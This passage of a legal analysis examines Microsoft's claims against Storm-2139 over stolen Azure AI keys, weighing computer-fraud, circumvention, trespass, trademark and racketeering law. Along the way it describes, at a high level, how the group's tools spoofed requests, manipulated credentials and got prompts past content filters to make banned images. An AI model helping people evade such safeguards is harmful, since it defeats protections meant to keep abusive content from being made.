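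A later case supports this explanation. In May 2026 Microsoft unsealed a suit in New York against a group it calls Fox Tempest. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) says the group had helped criminals disguise malware as legitimate software since May 2025. *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation* (2026), a post on the legal blog internetcases, reports that two defendants allegedly created more than 580 fraudulent Microsoft "tenants", or customer environments, and used them to get certificates that mark software as trustworthy. Anyone who opens an account, even under a false name, has to accept Microsoft's terms, and this time Microsoft pleaded breach of contract.

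On 22 May 2026 the court granted a preliminary injunction in full. It found Microsoft likely to succeed across its statutory and common-law claims, which would include the contract claim. The internetcases summary gives no separate reasoning on that claim, so it doesn't show how the judge dealt with acceptance of the terms under a forged identity.

An older case suggests that acceptance may not fully explain the absence of a contract claim. In December 2023, Microsoft filed a *Complaint* against three people in Vietnam, whose operation it tracks as Storm-1152, alleging that they used bots to open millions of Outlook email accounts. Every new account holder had to agree to the Microsoft Services Agreement, which bans fake accounts. Microsoft still did not sue for breach of contract. It argued that each false promise to follow the terms was wire fraud, and used that to support a racketeering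 claim. Microsoft may have chosen this approach partly because a successful racketeering plaintiff recovers triple damages and legal fees, while contract damages normally cover only the actual loss.

### Computer fraud and the users who made nothing forbidden

Microsoft's first claim is under a part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a "protected computer" without authorization and causes "damage and loss" by doing so. Almost any computer connected to the internet is a protected computer, so the dispute would be about the other elements.

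In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant did not exceed his authorized access when he took money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The search broke his department's policy, but the Court reasoned that he was entitled to reach that part of the database. It described the test as "gates-up-or-down," meaning that a person either may enter a given area of a computer or may not. It left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or contracts and policies can as well.

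The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind federal judges in Virginia, had already read the Act narrowly in *WEC Carolina Energy Solutions v. Miller* (2012). An employee had allegedly downloaded company files against company policy before joining a competitor. The court held that the Act does not cover misusing information that a person had permission to access. Virginia's federal courts had once been more generous to plaintiffs. In *America Online v. LCGM* (1998), a judge in the district where Microsoft later sued treated a breach of AOL's terms of service as enough to make a member's access unauthorized.

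After *Van Buren* and *WEC*, a paying customer who uses its own key to make pornography has probably not committed computer fraud. Microsoft also sued under a part of the Act that covers only access "without authorization", not exceeding authorized access. That part suits a case about stolen keys, because the group never had permission to enter. In *State Analysis v. American Financial Services Association* (2009), from the same district, the judge let a computer-fraud claim proceed against a company that had allegedly used a customer's password to get into a subscription database.

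Does 8 to 10 are the clearest test of this argument because Microsoft sues them for computer fraud, circumvention, trespass and tortious interference even though they apparently made nothing forbidden. If Microsoft is right about unauthorized access, using a stolen key to make a harmless cartoon is as unlawful as using one to make a sexual image of a celebrity, and the Code of Conduct is irrelevant to this claim. The Customer Agreement slightly supports the claim by showing that Microsoft licenses the service only to customers, but the login system shows much the same thing.

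These three users may have a better defense on intent. Microsoft alleges that they knowingly used the group's tools to gain unlawful access, but the only detail it gives about each of them individually is an apparent country of residence. A user who thought the relay's operator had paid for access might not have intended to enter without permission. Microsoft would need evidence of what the three knew about the keys.

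The weakest part of the claim is probably damage, which the Act defines as impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Making an image with a stolen key normally leaves Microsoft's computers working as before. Microsoft asserts in one sentence that the group caused damage, then describes costs: months of work by its staff and outside lawyers, and stolen services worth more than $5,000. It does not argue in this claim that draining customers' prepaid usage made the service less available to them, though it could.

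Loss should be easier to prove. The Act counts the reasonable cost of responding to an offense, and Microsoft needs only $5,000 of loss within a year. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), the Fourth Circuit held that the cost of investigating an intrusion can count, and revived a claim against a student who had gotten into Turnitin, a plagiarism checker, with a password meant for a university's students. The value of the stolen services is less certain to count, because the Act's definition ties lost revenue to an interruption of service. If Microsoft could not prove damage, it might rely on a different part of the Act, which covers unauthorized access to further a fraud and does not require damage.

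### Circumvention

US copyright law forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a protected work. Microsoft identifies the protected works in this case as its own Azure software, including the programs that route requests and filter content, not the images. It argues that its key system controls access to that software because a program must supply valid credentials to use it.

Judges disagree about whether using someone else's valid password counts as circumvention. In *I.M.S. Inquiry Management Systems v. Berkshire Information Systems* (2004), a New York federal judge held that it did not. The defendant had allegedly used a customer's password to enter a competitor's system. The judge reasoned that the defendant had gone through the password barrier in the ordinary way, but without permission. In *Actuate v. IBM* (2010), a California federal judge disagreed and refused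 to dismiss a claim over the unauthorized use of software license keys.

The statute offers some support for the *Actuate* view, since it defines circumvention to include avoiding or bypassing a measure "without the authority of the copyright owner". But that reading would turn many cases of password misuse into copyright cases, even if nobody copied anything. The *I.M.S.* view also has support in this court, where the judge in *State Analysis* followed it and dismissed the circumvention claim, while allowing the computer-fraud claim over the same password to continue. That decision does not bind the judge in Microsoft's case, but the facts are similar, which could hurt Microsoft's circumvention claim.

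Microsoft alleges more than the use of a stolen key, perhaps to avoid this problem. It says the software imitated genuine requests and "dynamically manipulated" keys and other credentials. It also says its system is designed to deliver a customer's content only to the address the customer specified, and that the group's tools effectively changed that address. *I.M.S.* would be easier to distinguish if the tools defeated a separate technical check. But if they only put a stolen key into a correctly formatted request, it would be hard to say what they circumvented.

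Microsoft's second theory is that the group also circumvented the content filters. This comes closer to enforcing the Code, since the filters block some of what the Code forbids. But a filter mainly controls whether a prompt produces an image, and it is not obvious that getting a prompt past it gives a user access to any copyrighted software they could not already use.

Researchers asked for an exemption from the circumvention ban so that they could test generative AI for bias and other problems, and in October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against it. One reason was that many of the difficulties they described came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from the ban. The Office was not considering stolen keys, but its reasoning makes it harder to assume that everyone who breaks a platform's rules or gets around its safeguards has violated copyright law.

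The trafficking claim concerns people who supplied tools designed mainly for circumvention, so it leaves out the ordinary users. It includes Yuen, although Microsoft says his relay was built for Google's cloud. Because Microsoft bases the claim on tools for getting past its own protections, it would have to explain how the relay fits.

For each of the two claims, Microsoft seeks $200 to $2,500 per act for at least 2,500 acts, as an alternative to its actual damages:

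- At the minimum rate, 2,500 × $200 = $500,000 per claim.
- At the maximum rate, 2,500 × $2,500 = $6.25 million per claim.

The two claims together would total between $1 million and $12.5 million if a court accepted both counts and did not treat them as overlapping. Microsoft does not explain how it arrived at 2,500, though it alleges elsewhere that the group made "thousands of harmful images".

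The complaint's closing list of requests includes actual damages and the defendants' profits, but not these statutory damages. The list skips from item 6 to item 9, so items may be missing. The omission could matter if the defendants never respond, because a federal court cannot award more in a default judgment than the plaintiff demanded in its pleadings. Microsoft could reply that it demanded statutory damages in paragraphs 111 and 117.

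### Tortious interference and trespass

Tortious interference is the only one of the seven claims that requires a contract. In *Chaves v. Johnson* (1985), the Virginia Supreme Court set out its four elements: a valid contract or business expectancy, the defendant's knowledge of it, intentional interference that causes a breach or termination, and resulting damage.

Microsoft plainly had contracts with the customers. People who trafficked in stolen Azure keys must also have known that the keys belonged to someone's account, though this is less certain for people who only used the image tool. The third element is the problem because Microsoft does not identify a customer that broke or ended its contract. It alleges that the group drained customers' funds and "impeded" the parties' ability to perform their obligations, but emptying a prepaid balance costs a customer money without necessarily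 causing a breach or ending the contract.

If the end-user clause covers use by a thief, Microsoft could argue that the group's banned images put the customers in breach. But Microsoft would then have to accuse the companies it calls victims of breaking their contracts. It could instead argue that it failed to provide usage that customers had paid for, but then Microsoft would be the one in breach, and the customers would be the more natural plaintiffs.

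The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, describes a broader form of interference that includes making the plaintiff's performance more expensive or burdensome. That would fit Microsoft's costs better, but the usual Virginia formula does not include it. Microsoft had stronger facts to allege in the Storm-1152 case, where it said a major customer had blocked all new sign-ups from Outlook and Hotmail addresses because of the fraudulent accounts. As pleaded, the Storm-2139 claim looks weak, even though the contracts themselves are not in doubt.

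The trespass claim requires some harm to Microsoft's property, but not a breach. In *America Online v. IMS* (1998), another case from this district, the judge held a spammer liable for trespass and treated a loss in the property's condition, quality or value as sufficient harm. Microsoft alleges a burden on its computers and damage to its goodwill. A few thousand image requests can't have strained Azure much, so Microsoft would probably have to rely on the damage to its goodwill and the cost of shutting the group out.

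### The trademark and racketeering claims

Microsoft argues that when the group made or distributed harmful images whose metadata named Microsoft, people could wrongly think the company had sponsored or approved the images. The software's ability to remove the metadata doesn't support this claim, because an image without the metadata can't mislead anyone in this way.

The defendants could answer that the metadata was accurate, since Microsoft's service did make the images and Microsoft's system added the label. Microsoft's better argument is that it did not approve the images. The Code gives this claim real support, because its content rules show that Microsoft did not want its service used for such images. This is one of the claims that Microsoft does not bring against Does 8 to 10.

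The racketeering claim treats the group as a continuing criminal enterprise that committed wire fraud and access-device fraud, which covers the misuse of codes and other means of getting into accounts. The terms of use matter little to this claim, apart from the allegation that the group wanted to avoid paying for licenses and usage. A bigger difficulty is the short period involved, because the Supreme Court held in *H.J. Inc. v. Northwestern Bell* (1989) that crimes spread over a few weeks or months are not a pattern of racketeering unless they threaten to continue. Microsoft's main dates, 26 July to 17 September 2024, are less than eight weeks apart, so Microsoft alleges that the group would probably resume if it got more keys, and that it targeted other AI companies as well.

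### Scholars' doubts and the court's orders

In December 2024, the month Microsoft sued, the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley published *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. They doubted that AI companies could enforce most of their terms. Copyright probably does not protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or most outputs, so they questioned whether a company has anything to license. They also warned that federal copyright law might override state-law contract claims, and that the computer-fraud and circumvention statutes would give companies only limited help.

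Most of these doubts matter less when the user has stolen a key. Microsoft doesn't need to own the images to keep unauthorized users out of its computers, and it has no contract claim for copyright law to override. The limits on computer fraud law mainly protect people who had permission to use the computers. The doubt about circumvention still matters, because courts disagree about borrowed passwords and that disagreement applies directly to stolen keys.

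Henderson and Lemley also observed that no model developer had gone beyond suspending accounts to seek money or an injunction for a breach of its terms. Microsoft obtained an injunction against Storm-2139, but on claims other than breach of contract. A plaintiff seeking an injunction must show, among other things, that it is likely to succeed, but one good claim can be enough. Neither Microsoft's announcement nor Law360's summary identifies which claims persuaded the judge.

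No defendant had a chance to oppose the earlier restraining order, and there is no public sign that anyone opposed the injunction. Hogan-Burney, then a general manager in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, and Ramsey, a technology litigator, acknowledge in *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* (2023) that this is common in Microsoft's cybercrime cases. They describe defendants who receive repeated notice by email and instant message but do not appear in court, after which the court can enter a default judgment.

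Hogan-Burney and Ramsey reject the criticism that such cases are not properly litigated. Microsoft submits sworn evidence, they argue, and judges question its witnesses and lawyers. That is a fair answer on the facts, since a judge can test whether someone really used stolen keys. It is less reassuring on unsettled law, such as whether a stolen key can circumvent anything, because no opposing lawyer is there to argue for *I.M.S.*
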